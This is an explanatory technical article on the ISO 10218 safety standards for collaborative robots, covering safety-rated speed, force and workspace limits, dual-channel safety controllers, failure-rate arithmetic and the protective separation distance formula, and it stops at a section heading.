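# Safety-rated speed, force and workspace limits for collaborative industrial robots, and what they offer AI agents

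## What are collaborative robots, and which standards limit them?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm that works in a space people may enter while it is running. Cobots typically pick, screw, glue or pack beside workers on a production line. With no fence to keep people away, their safety depends on limits on how fast the arm moves, where it can reach, how close it comes to a person and how hard it presses on one. The main source of these limits is ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) last revised in February 2025. Separate functions of the machine enforce the limits and stop the arm when it breaks one, whatever its working program has commanded. This separation is also relevant outside factories because a learned model can now replace the working program, and nobody can check such a model line by line.

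### The fence, and why firms wanted it gone

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* covers the robot arm alone. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more programmable axes, used where the public does not normally go. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a background article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), traces the industrial robot to a patent that the American engineer George Devol filed in 1954. Devol's Unimate followed stored step-by-step commands and could handle parts of up to 500 pounds. It was first put to practical use in a General Motors die-casting factory.

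Such an arm repeats its path even if someone is in the way, so factories put a fence around it. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the arm, which stays still until everyone has left and a worker outside resets the system. This protection depends very little on the robot itself, because the arm's speed and force hardly matter to people nearby if nobody can be inside the fence while it moves.

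Rockwell Automation's *Embracing the future of collaborative robots*, a vendor's account, gives the cost of fences and the floor space they take up as reasons to do without them. Fences also prevent a person and an arm from taking turns on the same part without a full halt each time. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, collaborative arms are also flexible, because makers design them for frequent redeployment and users often program them by leading the arm through the motion by hand. This lets firms use them in manual workplaces that had no such automation before.

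Removing the fence brings back the hazards it controlled. The arm can strike someone who reaches into its path without thinking. A brief blow from which the body can recoil is called transient contact. The arm can also trap a hand against a table or fixture, which is called quasi-static contact. This is often worse, because the hand cannot move away and the arm can keep pressing. The object the arm is holding can also be dangerous. Jasmeet Singh, a manufacturing executive interviewed by Manufacturing Dive, does not consider a robot with a sharp tool truly collaborative unless safeguards are in place. An object's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which covers complete installations, contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

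### A program that may be wrong, and functions that must hold

Safety limits for collaborative robots depend on the distinction between a robot's task program and its safety functions. The task program contains the instructions for the work, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper and lifting. People write it, change it often and make mistakes in it. If a box-stacking routine fails, for example, boxes land in the wrong place. A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. If the function that monitors the arm's speed fails, anyone within reach is in more danger from that moment, even if the arm has not yet done anything unusual.

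Suppose a mistyped coordinate in the box-stacking program sends the arm towards a worker at full speed. The speed-monitoring function compares the arm's measured speed with a set limit and stops the arm if it exceeds that limit. The limit might be 250 millimetres per second, which *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) gives as the ceiling for "reduced speed". Because the function uses no information about boxes or coordinates, a mistake about them cannot disable it.

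This only works if the safety function is much more dependable than the program. Engineers call a function safety-rated when they have built and assessed it to keep dangerous failures below a stated rate and to respond to faults in a predictable way. Its grade of reliability is called its performance level. When the function detects a breach or a fault, it puts the machine into a safe state. For a robot arm, that usually means a protective stop, which the machine triggers itself, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers. Stopping can still cause harm, because an arm that halts on top of someone's hand keeps it pinned, and a gripper that loses power can drop its load. Both parts of the 2025 standard therefore have a clause on moving the arm without drive power.

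A speed monitor enforces whatever limit somebody has entered, so if that limit is too high for the task, the monitor will permit a dangerous speed. The task program also remains part of the safety case. ISO counts it as part of the robot application, along with the tool, the workpieces and the surrounding equipment, because a new program can create a new place to trap a finger, for example by bringing the gripper down beside a table edge. The limits hold even if the program is wrong, but whoever chooses them has to consider the kinds of movement the program can produce.

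### Who is responsible for what

The general method for risk assessment comes from ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk. An engineer sets out what the machine is for and how people will use it, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and judges whether the risk needs reducing. The outcome determines which safety functions an installation needs and what their limits should be.

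Three parties share the work. The manufacturer builds the arm, which counts as an incomplete machine under Part 1 because it has no tool or task yet. The integrator adds the gripper, sensors, layout and program to make a working installation, then assesses the installation and sets its limits. The user is the organisation that runs it, usually an employer, and the operators are the people who work at it. One firm can fill several of these roles. For example, a factory that buys an arm and installs it with its own staff is also the integrator.

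Integrators bear most of the burden, and the 2025 edition adds to it. Hartmann and colleagues, who compared the old and new texts clause by clause, found that Part 2 now relies entirely on ISO 12100 for the risk assessment method, which the 2011 edition had explained step by step. The list of tasks the integrator must consider grew from 10 to 22 and now includes commissioning, software integration and disposal. Part 2 also has a new clause on assessing contact between moving parts and operators.

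### How the standards grew

The present series began in 2006 with ISO 10218-1, which covered only the robot. In 2011 ISO revised that part and published the first edition of Part 2, which covered integration. Part 2 had a short clause naming four methods of collaboration, but it lacked the technical detail an integrator would need to apply them. Hartmann and colleagues write in their introduction that the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robotics, but their own comparison shows that it did.

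In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. It set detailed limits on force, pressure and speed for contact between people and robots, and for most of a decade integrators had to read it alongside ISO 10218. The revision that merged the documents took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO says the new Part 2 incorporates "most of the requirements" of the specification, although some commentary describes the specification as "fully absorbed".

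The method for calculating how far a moving robot must stay from a person went into Annex L, which is normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow the annex too. The tables of force and pressure limits for the human body went into Annex M, which is informative rather than mandatory, although the main text refers to them. Hartmann and colleagues' description of formerly supplementary methods as now mandatory is therefore right for the distance calculation but only partly right for the contact limits.

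The new edition also has requirements for cybersecurity, which the 2011 text did not mention, and sorts robots into two classes with different reliability requirements for their control systems. In Part 1, the number of defined terms rose from 38 to 81, and the design chapter roughly tripled in length.

ISO 10218 is a type-C standard, meaning that it deals with one kind of machine and that its provisions take precedence where they differ from those of more general machinery standards. It assumes workplaces where the people present are working adults, and it excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile base, but the standard does not cover the hazards of the base driving around. Part 1 does not apply to robots built before its publication.

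The European committee CEN approved Part 2 of the new text without modification in January 2025. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition, gives March 2027 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. The US counterpart is R15.06-2025, which ANSI publishes with the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body. All these documents are for sale, and ISO releases only the opening pages and table of contents for free, so much of what circulates about individual clauses is second-hand.

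### From collaborative robot to collaborative application

The 2011 edition of Part 2 defined a collaborative robot as a type of machine. The 2025 edition drops that term and "collaborative operation". Its drafters explain that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application."

A collaborative task is a part of the robot's sequence in which the robot application and an operator are in the same safeguarded space. An application with at least one such task is a collaborative application, even if the rest of its sequence keeps people out. ANSI notes that in the American edition, a safeguarded space no longer implies a physical barrier, because sensors and scanners can also protect it.

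A robot arm that moves tissue boxes with a soft gripper may be suitable for work beside people, but the same arm with the same certificates may not be if a blade replaces the gripper. The definition also does not restrict collaborative applications to small, light arms. A large robot can qualify if sensors reliably stop it before anyone reaches it.

Manufacturing Dive reports that, after the change, buyers can no longer purchase a cobot off the shelf and assume that people can safely work next to it; each installation needs its own assessment and documentation. This was already the integrator's job before 2025, but the label made it easy to forget. The revised American standard also discourages the word "cobot", according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*, though the industry will probably keep using it. The article traces the word to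 lighter machines meant to reduce injury by drawing their power from the human worker, whereas the arms now sold as cobots are motor-driven.

### Three ways of sharing space, or four

Manufacturing Dive counts four ways for people and robots to share space under the new text of the standard, while IBF Solutions counts three. The tables of contents that ISO publishes for the standard's two parts resolve the disagreement.

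| Name in the 2011 edition | Name in the 2025 edition | Place in Part 1 (2025) | Place in Part 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Monitored-standstill | 5.5.5, among other safety functions | 5.5.8, among safety functions |
| Hand guiding | Hand-guided control (HGC) | 5.10.2, collaborative capabilities | 5.14.4, collaborative applications |
| Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) | Unchanged | 5.10.3, collaborative capabilities | 5.14.5, collaborative applications |
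| Power and force limiting (PFL) | Unchanged | 5.10.4, collaborative capabilities | 5.14.6, collaborative applications |

The 2025 edition has three methods. The former fourth method is now a general safety function with a new name, which monitors the arm while it is at rest and triggers a stop if it detects any movement. The change makes sense because a standstill is useful in many installations, with or without a fence, and the other methods can use it. A worker can still step in to load a part while the arm holds still, and this still seems to meet the definition of a collaborative task because the worker and the robot application are in the same safeguarded space.

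Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving arm far enough from a person that it can stop before they touch. Sensors such as laser scanners track where people are, and the arm slows or halts as they approach. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. It does this partly through the control system and partly through rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings. IBF Solutions reports that power and force limiting has become much more important in recent years and that robots that use it usually work without traditional fences. The safety functions can be built into the robot, a separate protective device or both, and one application can switch between methods during its sequence.

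In hand-guided control, by contrast, a person directs the movement. In Rockwell Automation's description of the older version, the operator stops the robot, enters the cell and then moves the arm by hand. A typical use is fitting a heavy part, where the arm carries the weight and the worker steers the part into place. The operator usually holds a three-position enabling switch, which permits motion only in its middle position, so the arm stops if the operator lets go or clenches the switch in alarm. Leading an arm by hand to teach it a path looks similar, but that records a program for later, whereas in hand-guided control the robot does the task while the person guides it.

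When a person steers the arm, a faulty task program matters less, but the safety functions are still necessary. A control fault could drive the arm faster than the operator intends while the operator is standing right beside it, and other people who aren't holding a switch may also be within reach. Hand-guided control also raises hazards that the other two methods scarcely do. Steering an arm for a whole shift can cause harm through strain and vibration, as using a power tool can, even if the arm never exceeds a speed limit. The table in BSI's edition that matches clauses to European machinery law links hand-guided control to the requirements on ergonomics, control devices and vibration, and to the section of the law on hand-held and hand-guided machinery.

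## How does the safety controller enforce speed and workspace limits?

A robot's safety functions run on a part of its control system called the safety controller. The task program runs on another part, the standard controller, which also drives the motors.

### From a command to the motors

Suppose a task program contains an instruction to move the gripper to a bin at one metre per second. The standard controller plans a path, converts it into angles for each joint and passes them to the drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. Each motor turns the next section of the arm through a gear. Sensors measure the joint angles so the drives can correct any error.

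The safety controller works from the joint sensors, regardless of the instruction the robot was given. *Safety system for industrial robot*, a patent from the Danish collaborative-arm maker Universal Robots, describes one way to do this. Each joint has a position sensor on each side of its gear, and two separate branches of the safety system work out the joint's angle. One branch reads the angle directly from the sensor on the arm side. The other counts the motor's revolutions and divides by the gear ratio. If the ratio were 100 to 1, for example, 25 turns of the motor should move the joint by 90 degrees. If the arm-side sensor showed 85 degrees, a sensor, the gear or a calculation would be wrong, and the robot would stop even if it had not broken any limit.

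Both branches then calculate each joint's speed from the change in its angle over a short interval. A joint that turns 0.2 degrees in 10 milliseconds is turning at 20 degrees per second, so a point 0.8 metres from its axis is moving at about 280 millimetres per second, which would exceed a limit of 250 millimetres per second. The tool's motion depends on every joint, so each branch feeds all the joint angles into a model of the arm's geometry to calculate the tool's position and speed. If a software fault in the standard controller or a defective drive makes the arm move too fast, the same check catches it.

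Either branch can cut power to the motors on its own. A patented design may differ from what a company sells, but Universal Robots' current manuals describe the same two-channel arrangement in general terms.

### Two channels that check each other

The manuals class this arrangement as Category 3. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines the categories by how a control system responds to faults. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues explain them in *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), written for IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers. In Categories B and 1, a single channel performs the safety function and relies on well-chosen components to resist faults, so one fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds automatic tests at intervals, but a fault between tests can disable the function until the next test detects it.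 In Category 3, no single fault causes the loss of the safety function, and the system detects such faults where reasonably practicable. Category 4 must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

The checks matter as much as the duplication. If one of two sensors froze at a constant reading and nobody noticed, the arm would keep running with one working channel, and a second fault would leave it with none. Comparing the channels exposes the frozen sensor as soon as the joint moves. Texas Instruments (2022), which makes chips for such controllers, explains that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 then required the robot to stay in its safe state until someone corrected the fault.

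A broken connection in the wiring also triggers a safe response. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, cutting one of the wires in the emergency stop circuit makes the robot stop. A pair of "moving" outputs carries a low voltage while the arm moves, so a neighbouring machine that loses the connection will treat the robot as moving.

Two identical channels can contain the same mistake and produce the same wrong result. In the patent, Universal Robots therefore makes the branches as different as possible. Two teams of programmers write the software, different compilers translate it, and it runs on different microprocessors. The branches also measure the angles with different hardware and cut the power in different ways. Hauke and colleagues write that IFA generally assumes such diversity to be of major benefit in its day-to-day work.

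### Three ways of stopping

Stop categories describe what happens to the motors' power. They come from IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, and are unrelated to Categories B to 4. The manual and Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* for its UR15 arm assign them as follows.

| Stop category | What happens | Where Universal Robots uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drives lose power at once | A safety limit exceeded, or a fault in the safety system |
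| 1 | The drives slow the arm to a standstill, then lose power | Emergency stop button |
| 2 | The drives slow the arm to a standstill and keep their power | Safeguard stop, triggered by an external device such as a scanner |

A category 2 stop is suitable when a person approaches a robot that is working normally. The arm slows down along its planned path, holds its position under power and can continue when the person leaves. *Taming the robot* (Kock, Bredahl and colleagues, 2006) describes an early version by the robot maker ABB that saved time on each cycle and reduced brake wear.

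A category 0 stop doesn't use the drives to bring the robot to rest, because if the robot is faulty, the drives may be the cause. In the joint that Universal Robots patented, losing power releases a ratchet that catches a ring on the motor's shaft. The ring can slip against friction, so the joint stops without a jolt that would overload the arm. The arm may leave its planned path during the stop because nothing is steering it.

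An emergency stop also removes power, but only after the drives have slowed the arm. In the patent, the safety system uses its duplicate speed measurements to confirm that the arm is decelerating during this phase. The company warns against using the emergency stop as a safeguard, because it only works if a person presses the button.

### Limits on position and speed

Kock and colleagues describe how engineers restricted a robot's movement before software limits. Cams on the robot's axes tripped position switches when the arm turned too far. ABB's SafeMove, a safety computer for its robots, replaced the cams with software limits. The cams covered only the three main axes, whereas SafeMove could limit all six and keep the arm inside or outside three-dimensional zones. Engineers could then place fences closer to the robot, because the fences no longer had to enclose every position the arm could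 physically reach.

These safety functions are now standard equipment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required only a few safety functions, that the 2025 edition requires more than 20, and that every robot manufacturer falls short of the new requirements in some way. Hartmann and colleagues list limits on stopping time and stopping distance among the additions. Universal Robots already offers both, along with the following limits on position and speed.

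| Function | What it limits | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | The range of angles each joint may take | — |
| Joint speed | How fast each joint turns | 1.15° per second |
| Safety planes | Where the tool, flange and elbow may go | 40 mm |
| Tool orientation | How far the tool may tilt from a set direction | 3° |
| Tool and elbow speed | How fast these points travel | 50 mm/s |
| Stopping time | How long the arm would need to stop | 50 ms |
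| Stopping distance | How far the arm would travel while stopping | 40 mm |

Joint limits are the simplest to monitor because each needs only the reading from one joint. A limit on joint position can stop the base from turning towards a walkway. A limit on joint speed is useful near singularities, which are positions where the arm's joints line up so that a small movement of the tool requires a very fast movement of a joint. The elbow or wrist can then swing quickly while the tool stays well within its own speed limit.

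A safety plane is an invisible wall that the integrator defines in software. The safety controller keeps selected points of the robot on the permitted side. These points are the flange where the tool attaches, the elbow, and up to two points on the tool, each with a radius around it. A long workpiece can still stick out through the plane if the integrator has not placed one of the points at its end. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* states that positions and speeds are relative to the robot's base. If someone remounts the arm 10 centimetres to the left, the planes move with it. If the arm is on a moving platform, its speed relative to a bystander also includes the platform's speed, which the arm's speed limit does not cover.

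Tilt matters when a tool is dangerous if pointed the wrong way, such as a high-pressure water jet that points sideways when it should point down, an example from Kock and colleagues. SafeMove could check that the tool's position and direction were within tolerance before the jet came on, and could shut down both the robot and the jet if the tool strayed. This requires a connection to the tool's controls. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not protect the end effector (the tool or gripper) or monitor whether it works.

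The speed limit for the tool also covers the elbow, which can swing out towards a person while the tool barely moves. Universal Robots considers monitoring these two points equivalent to monitoring the whole arm, reasoning that no section between them can move faster than its endpoints. That is true of a single rigid section, but there are wrist joints between the elbow and the tool tip. When an arm pivots around the tip of a long tool, the wrist moves faster than the tip, so the limit on joint speed has to cover such cases.

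The stopping limits work differently. The controller continually calculates the time and distance the arm would need to stop from its present motion, and slows the robot before either would exceed its limit. A fast, outstretched arm needs more of both. Integrators need the stopping time and distance to work out how far a robot must stay from people. According to Universal Robots, using both limits also removes the need for periodic checks of stopping performance.

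### Is the tolerance inside or outside the limit?

A tolerance of 50 millimetres per second could lie above or below the speed limit. If the limit is 250 and the tolerance lies above it, the arm could reach 300 before the robot intervened. If the tolerance lies below it, the robot would start to intervene at 200 so that the arm never reached 250.

Universal Robots' wording suggests that the tolerance lies inside the limit. The company states that the function for the tool's speed and position "will not allow motion to exceed any limit settings", and it describes the stop as a way to prevent the excess. For joint position, it tells integrators that they need not consider stopping time and distance, because the arm will not violate the limit. A plane 40 millimetres beyond a worker's normal reach should therefore keep the whole 40 millimetres free. However, a tolerance inside the limit reduces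 the usable speed and space. With a limit of 250 millimetres per second, it reduces the permitted speed by a fifth.

This is only an interpretation, because the table is simplified and does not define "tolerance". The statements also describe a robot that is working properly. The manual separately provides for a category 0 stop when the arm has exceeded a limit, which suggests that a fault can take the arm past the limit, and an arm takes time to stop. An integrator who has little clearance to spare should measure the overshoot on the real installation, with the heaviest load the robot will carry.

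### 250 millimetres per second, and limits that change

The standard uses the same figure, 250 millimetres per second, in more than one context, including manual mode, in which a person stands near the arm to teach it or test a program. Universal Robots' arms initially limit the tool to this speed in manual mode. The person can raise the speed with a slider on the handheld control panel, but the limit returns to 250 each time they activate the three-position enabling switch. When the switch stops the arm, it uses a category 2 stop. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft of the new edition, an engineer at the automation firm welcomes a clarification that safety functions must monitor the speed of most robots in reduced-speed manual mode.

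Part 2 of the 2025 standard also requires complete installations to have a reduced-speed safety function with the same speed limit. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the function's default performance level as d. At the speed limit, the arm moves 25 centimetres in a second, which usually gives a person time to notice and step back, although the arm can still crush a trapped hand.

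Universal Robots uses the word "reduced" more broadly, for a second, stricter set of limits that an integrator can store. The robot switches to this set when the arm crosses a chosen plane or an outside device sends a signal. The stricter limits can cover the position and speed of the joints and tool, force, momentum, power, and stopping time and distance. In an example from the company's patent, a robot serving a milling machine can move fast inside the machine, where it is unlikely to hit anyone, and slows down when it comes out.

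Switching to stricter limits takes time. When the arm triggers the switch by crossing a plane, Universal Robots allows a margin of 2 centimetres for the change. When an external signal triggers it, the new limits can take up to 500 milliseconds to apply. An arm moving at one metre per second could travel half a metre in that time, so a scanner that sends this signal has to detect a person well before the arm can reach them. The input is active when its voltage is low, so a broken wire also triggers the stricter limits.

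### How rare is a dangerous failure?

Some failures of a safety function are harmless, such as stopping the arm for no reason. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. The average frequency of dangerous failures per hour is called the PFH, and each performance level in ISO 13849-1 corresponds to a range of PFH values.

| Performance level | PFH | Continuous running per dangerous failure |
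|---|---|---|
| a | 1E-05 to 1E-04 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3E-06 to 1E-05 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1E-06 to 3E-06 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1E-07 to 1E-06 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1E-08 to 1E-07 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Universal Robots gives a PFH below 1.8E-07, or 0.00000018 dangerous failures per hour, for each of its safety functions. This figure falls in the band for level d. At that rate, a function would fail dangerously once in about 630 years of continuous running on average, and a thousand robots running day and night would together have about 1.6 such failures a year in any one function. A failure could injure someone only if the arm also did something that called for the failed function while a person was in the way.

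The robot is rarely the only device involved. Suppose a laser scanner detects a person, a separate logic unit processes its signal and the robot then stops. A dangerous failure of any of the three would defeat the whole function, so their frequencies add up. With illustrative figures of 8E-08 for the scanner and 1E-08 for the logic unit, the sum is:

8E-08 + 1E-08 + 1.8E-07 = 2.7E-07

This total failure rate equals one dangerous failure in about 420 years, which is still within the band for performance level d. The robot contributes two-thirds of it, so a better scanner would reduce it only a little.

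The arithmetic is different inside a Category 3 device, because both channels have to fail before the function is lost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and that tests find any failed channel within an hour. If the channels failed independently, both would be out of action together only about once in 5 billion hours. But if one failure in 50 disabled both channels at once, that would happen about once in 5 million hours, a thousand times as often. In this example, nearly all the remaining risk comes from causes that the two channels share.

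The PFH covers only some of the ways a safety function can fail. Hauke and colleagues point out that statistical methods can only approximate it. They also distinguish component failures from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, software or installation and from conditions such as a power cut. The standard lists measures to take against systematic failures because nobody can calculate a rate for them. DGUV's *The use of safety components and standard components for implementing safety functions* (2011), from the German accident insurers' association, warns that some users wrongly treat the calculated performance level as sufficient proof of safety.

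### How independent is the safety controller?

Manufacturers often describe the safety system as independent of the robot's ordinary controls, and Kock and colleagues describe SafeMove this way. SafeMove calculates the robot's position in its own safety-rated computer, but that computer sits in the same cabinet as the standard controller and exchanges data with it over an internal network. It also uses the same position sensors that the standard controller uses to steer the arm.

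Because the two computers share sensors, SafeMove checks that the sensor signals are plausible and compares the arm's behaviour with a separate model of its mechanics. After a power cut and at the start of each shift, someone must also verify that the computers agree on the arm's position. For this check, the robot touches a switch at a known place in its cell, typically once every 24 hours. Another routine tests the brakes, which both computers also rely on.

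Universal Robots' patent describes a sensor on each side of the gear, which makes a broken gear or a bad reading easier to detect. But both sensors are on the same circuit board, along with the brake's solenoid. Both branches also need a description of the tool and its load to calculate momentum or the speed of the tool's tip. If the integrator enters the wrong tool length, both branches will calculate the same wrong result.

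A shared power supply is another weak point. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two standard industrial controllers arranged as two channels. An overvoltage in the supply could make both fail at once, even if their designs differed. Designers can address this with measures such as overvoltage protection and outputs that cause a stop when they lose power.

The safety function must keep working however the standard controller fails. Hauke and colleagues explain how software can enforce this when both kinds of function run on shared equipment. Ordinary code must not overwrite safety-related values, and safety-related signals must always have priority. They rule out combining the two kinds of signal with a logical OR, because the arm could then move if either the safety function or the ordinary program permitted it. With an AND, it can move only if both do. The standard controller can still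 safely use information from the safety side. For example, the task program on an ABB robot can read and use the state of the safety inputs.

The standard controller also appears to help keep the arm within its limits. According to Universal Robots' manual for the UR5e, another of its arms, the robot slows down if it might take too long to stop. The safety function repeats the same calculation and triggers a category 0 stop if the arm will exceed the limit or already has. The manual does not specify which part slows the arm, but the standard controller probably does, since the safety function is described as a second calculation that leads to a stop. If so, when a fault prevents the standard controller from slowing the arm, the safety function stops it abruptly. Production time is lost, but the arm does not run too fast.

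This division matters more when a person is already in contact with the arm. Universal Robots' force limit stops the arm, with a performance level of d, when the tool or elbow presses too hard. The arm then backs off to where it was before it exceeded the limit, which frees a hand caught against a table. But the standard controller performs this movement, and Universal Robots states that it is not part of the safety function, so it has no performance level. An integrator therefore has to assume that the arm may stay where it stopped, and has to provide another way to free a trapped person.

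The three wrist joints can also exceed the force limit if the integrator switches off a separate function that limits their clamping torque. Calculating an acceptable force is another problem, and the answer depends on the part of the body involved.

### A light arm in place of a second channel

ABB's YuMi, a small collaborative robot for light assembly, relies much more on its physical design, which ABB calls passive safety in its *FAQ*. The arms are light, the edges round, the padding soft and the payload low, so a collision has little force. Software also detects collisions by measuring each joint motor's current, which rises when the arm meets resistance.

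This collision detection has a performance level of b and only a single channel, so one fault could disable it. At the highest failure rate allowed for level b, it would fail dangerously once every 11 years of continuous running, compared with once every 630 years for Universal Robots' functions. The design makes sense only if a collision at full speed is tolerable without any detection. ABB claims that the robot as supplied cannot cause irreversible injury except to the eyes, which the gripper's fingers could injure, so it recommends safety goggles. It tells customers to assess the gripper, fixtures and surrounding equipment separately.

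In separate answers, the same page describes the detection as a "PL b safety rated function" and as "non-safety-rated". These descriptions conflict because a performance level is a safety rating. A buyer who wants to rely on the function in a risk assessment would need the certificate.

When ABB wrote the page, it planned to release an updated SafeMove for the single-arm YuMi at the end of March 2020, with functions at performance level d. These functions monitor the arm's speed and position and can define zones, for example to keep the arm away from a person's face. ABB adds that SafeMove monitors only the robot, so the robot needs external sensors to react to people.

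### Class I and Class II

The 2011 edition was poorly suited to designs like YuMi's because it required level d and Category 3 for the safety functions of all industrial robots, however small. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. Hartmann and colleagues report that a Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need level b. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and needs level d.

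Freda and Pera (2025), of the Italian accident insurer Inail, explain that a robot's class depends on the manipulator's maximum capability without any safety functions. A manufacturer cannot take a powerful arm, limit it to 250 millimetres per second in software and sell it as Class I. That would be circular, because the arm would need those safety functions to qualify for the class that allows them to be less reliable. ANSI lists a test method for measuring the maximum force of Class I robots among the changes in the new edition.

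Few robots are likely to qualify for Class I. A Class I arm can never move faster than the speed other robots are limited to while a person is teaching them, which is too slow for much production work. ABB describes YuMi as light and padded, but that would not be enough to put it in Class I, because the class also limits speed and force. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II.

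According to IBF Solutions, the new edition has also largely dropped the blanket rule of level d with Category 3 for Class II. An annex to Part 2 lists a default level for each safety function, such as d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop. Designers who depart from these defaults must carry out a more extensive risk assessment. The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them can now presume that their machines meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

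In the draft that KEBA's engineers discussed, a robot could do without a two-channel structure if its PFH was below 4.43E-07. Universal Robots' figure of 1.8E-07 is below this limit, as is the 2.7E-07 for the chain of scanner, logic unit and robot. The engineers wondered whether single-channel safety systems would now appear in robotics. These could be cheaper, and modern chips can test themselves thoroughly. But a second channel gives some protection against faults that nobody thought to include in the calculation, provided the two channels do not share them. Even with an excellent PFH, a single-channel robot would depend much more on whether its designers had listed every fault.

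## How far must a moving robot stay from a person?

In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which a moving arm could still stop before a person reached it. An integrator needs it to decide where a scanner should trigger a stop, or how fast the arm may run when someone is two metres away. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066 and is now in the normative Annex L of ISO 10218-2.

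### The six terms

Suppose a worker starts walking towards a moving arm. At first the arm carries on at the same speed, because the sensor has to detect the worker, the safety controller has to process the signal and the drives have to respond. This delay is the reaction time. The arm then brakes, which takes the stopping time. The worker keeps walking throughout. The formula adds up the ground that both of them cover, plus three allowances for what the sensors cannot measure exactly:

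Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

| Term | What it covers | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's travel while the system reacts and the robot stops | Person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) |
| Sr | The robot's travel while the system reacts | Robot's speed × reaction time |
| Ss | The robot's travel while it brakes | Robot's speed × stopping time ÷ 2, at constant deceleration |
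| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor's position and resolution |
| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | The sensor's measurement tolerance |
| Zr | Uncertainty about the robot's position | The robot's accuracy |

Only movement that closes the gap between the person and the robot counts. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021) write the first three terms as integrals of speed over time, because people and robots do not always move steadily. The table uses simpler products of speed and time, which assume that the person moves at a constant speed and the robot holds its speed until it starts to brake.

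If nothing measures the person's speed, the formula assumes 1.6 metres per second. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the default walking speed. It is a brisk walk of nearly 6 kilometres per hour, so it does not cover someone who runs. The formula uses it even for someone standing still with their back to the robot, because they could turn and walk towards it.

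A lower assumed speed shortens the distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), a study in which people repeatedly entered the workspace of a UR5 arm, assumes 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. With the study's other figures and constant deceleration, the distance comes to about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 at the default speed. The researchers used the distance as a benchmark and measured how long the robot spent closer than that.

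The intrusion distance, C, depends on what the sensor can detect. A scanner at shin height detects legs, but a person leaning forward can have a hand well ahead of their feet. The integrator has to add that reach to the distance.

### A worked example

Suppose an arm is moving towards a person at 1.0 metre per second. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop at constant deceleration. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres.

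| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion and uncertainty | — | 0.20 |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.09 |

The person's walking accounts for well over half of the total. A fast arm needs a large gap mainly because it takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to walk. At 0.25 metres per second with the same deceleration, the arm stops in 0.075 seconds and the required distance falls to 0.51 metres. Even an arm that is barely moving needs 0.36 metres, because the person still walks 0.16 metres during the reaction time and the allowances stay the same.

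Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required separation at the original speed, since both the person and the arm keep moving. Brakes twice as strong would reduce the separation by about 0.32 metres, and 0.24 metres of that would come from the person having less time to walk while the arm stops.

The formula also works in reverse. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, solve it for the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at a given distance:

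v = √(vh² + (a × Tr)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × Tr − vh

Here vh is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, Tr is the reaction time, S is the current distance and C stands for all the allowances together. The worked example's deceleration is 3.33 metres per second squared, which gives these limits:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 0.36 m | 0 |
| 0.51 m | 0.25 m/s |
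| 0.80 m | 0.65 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 1.43 m/s |

### A published example that comes out too short

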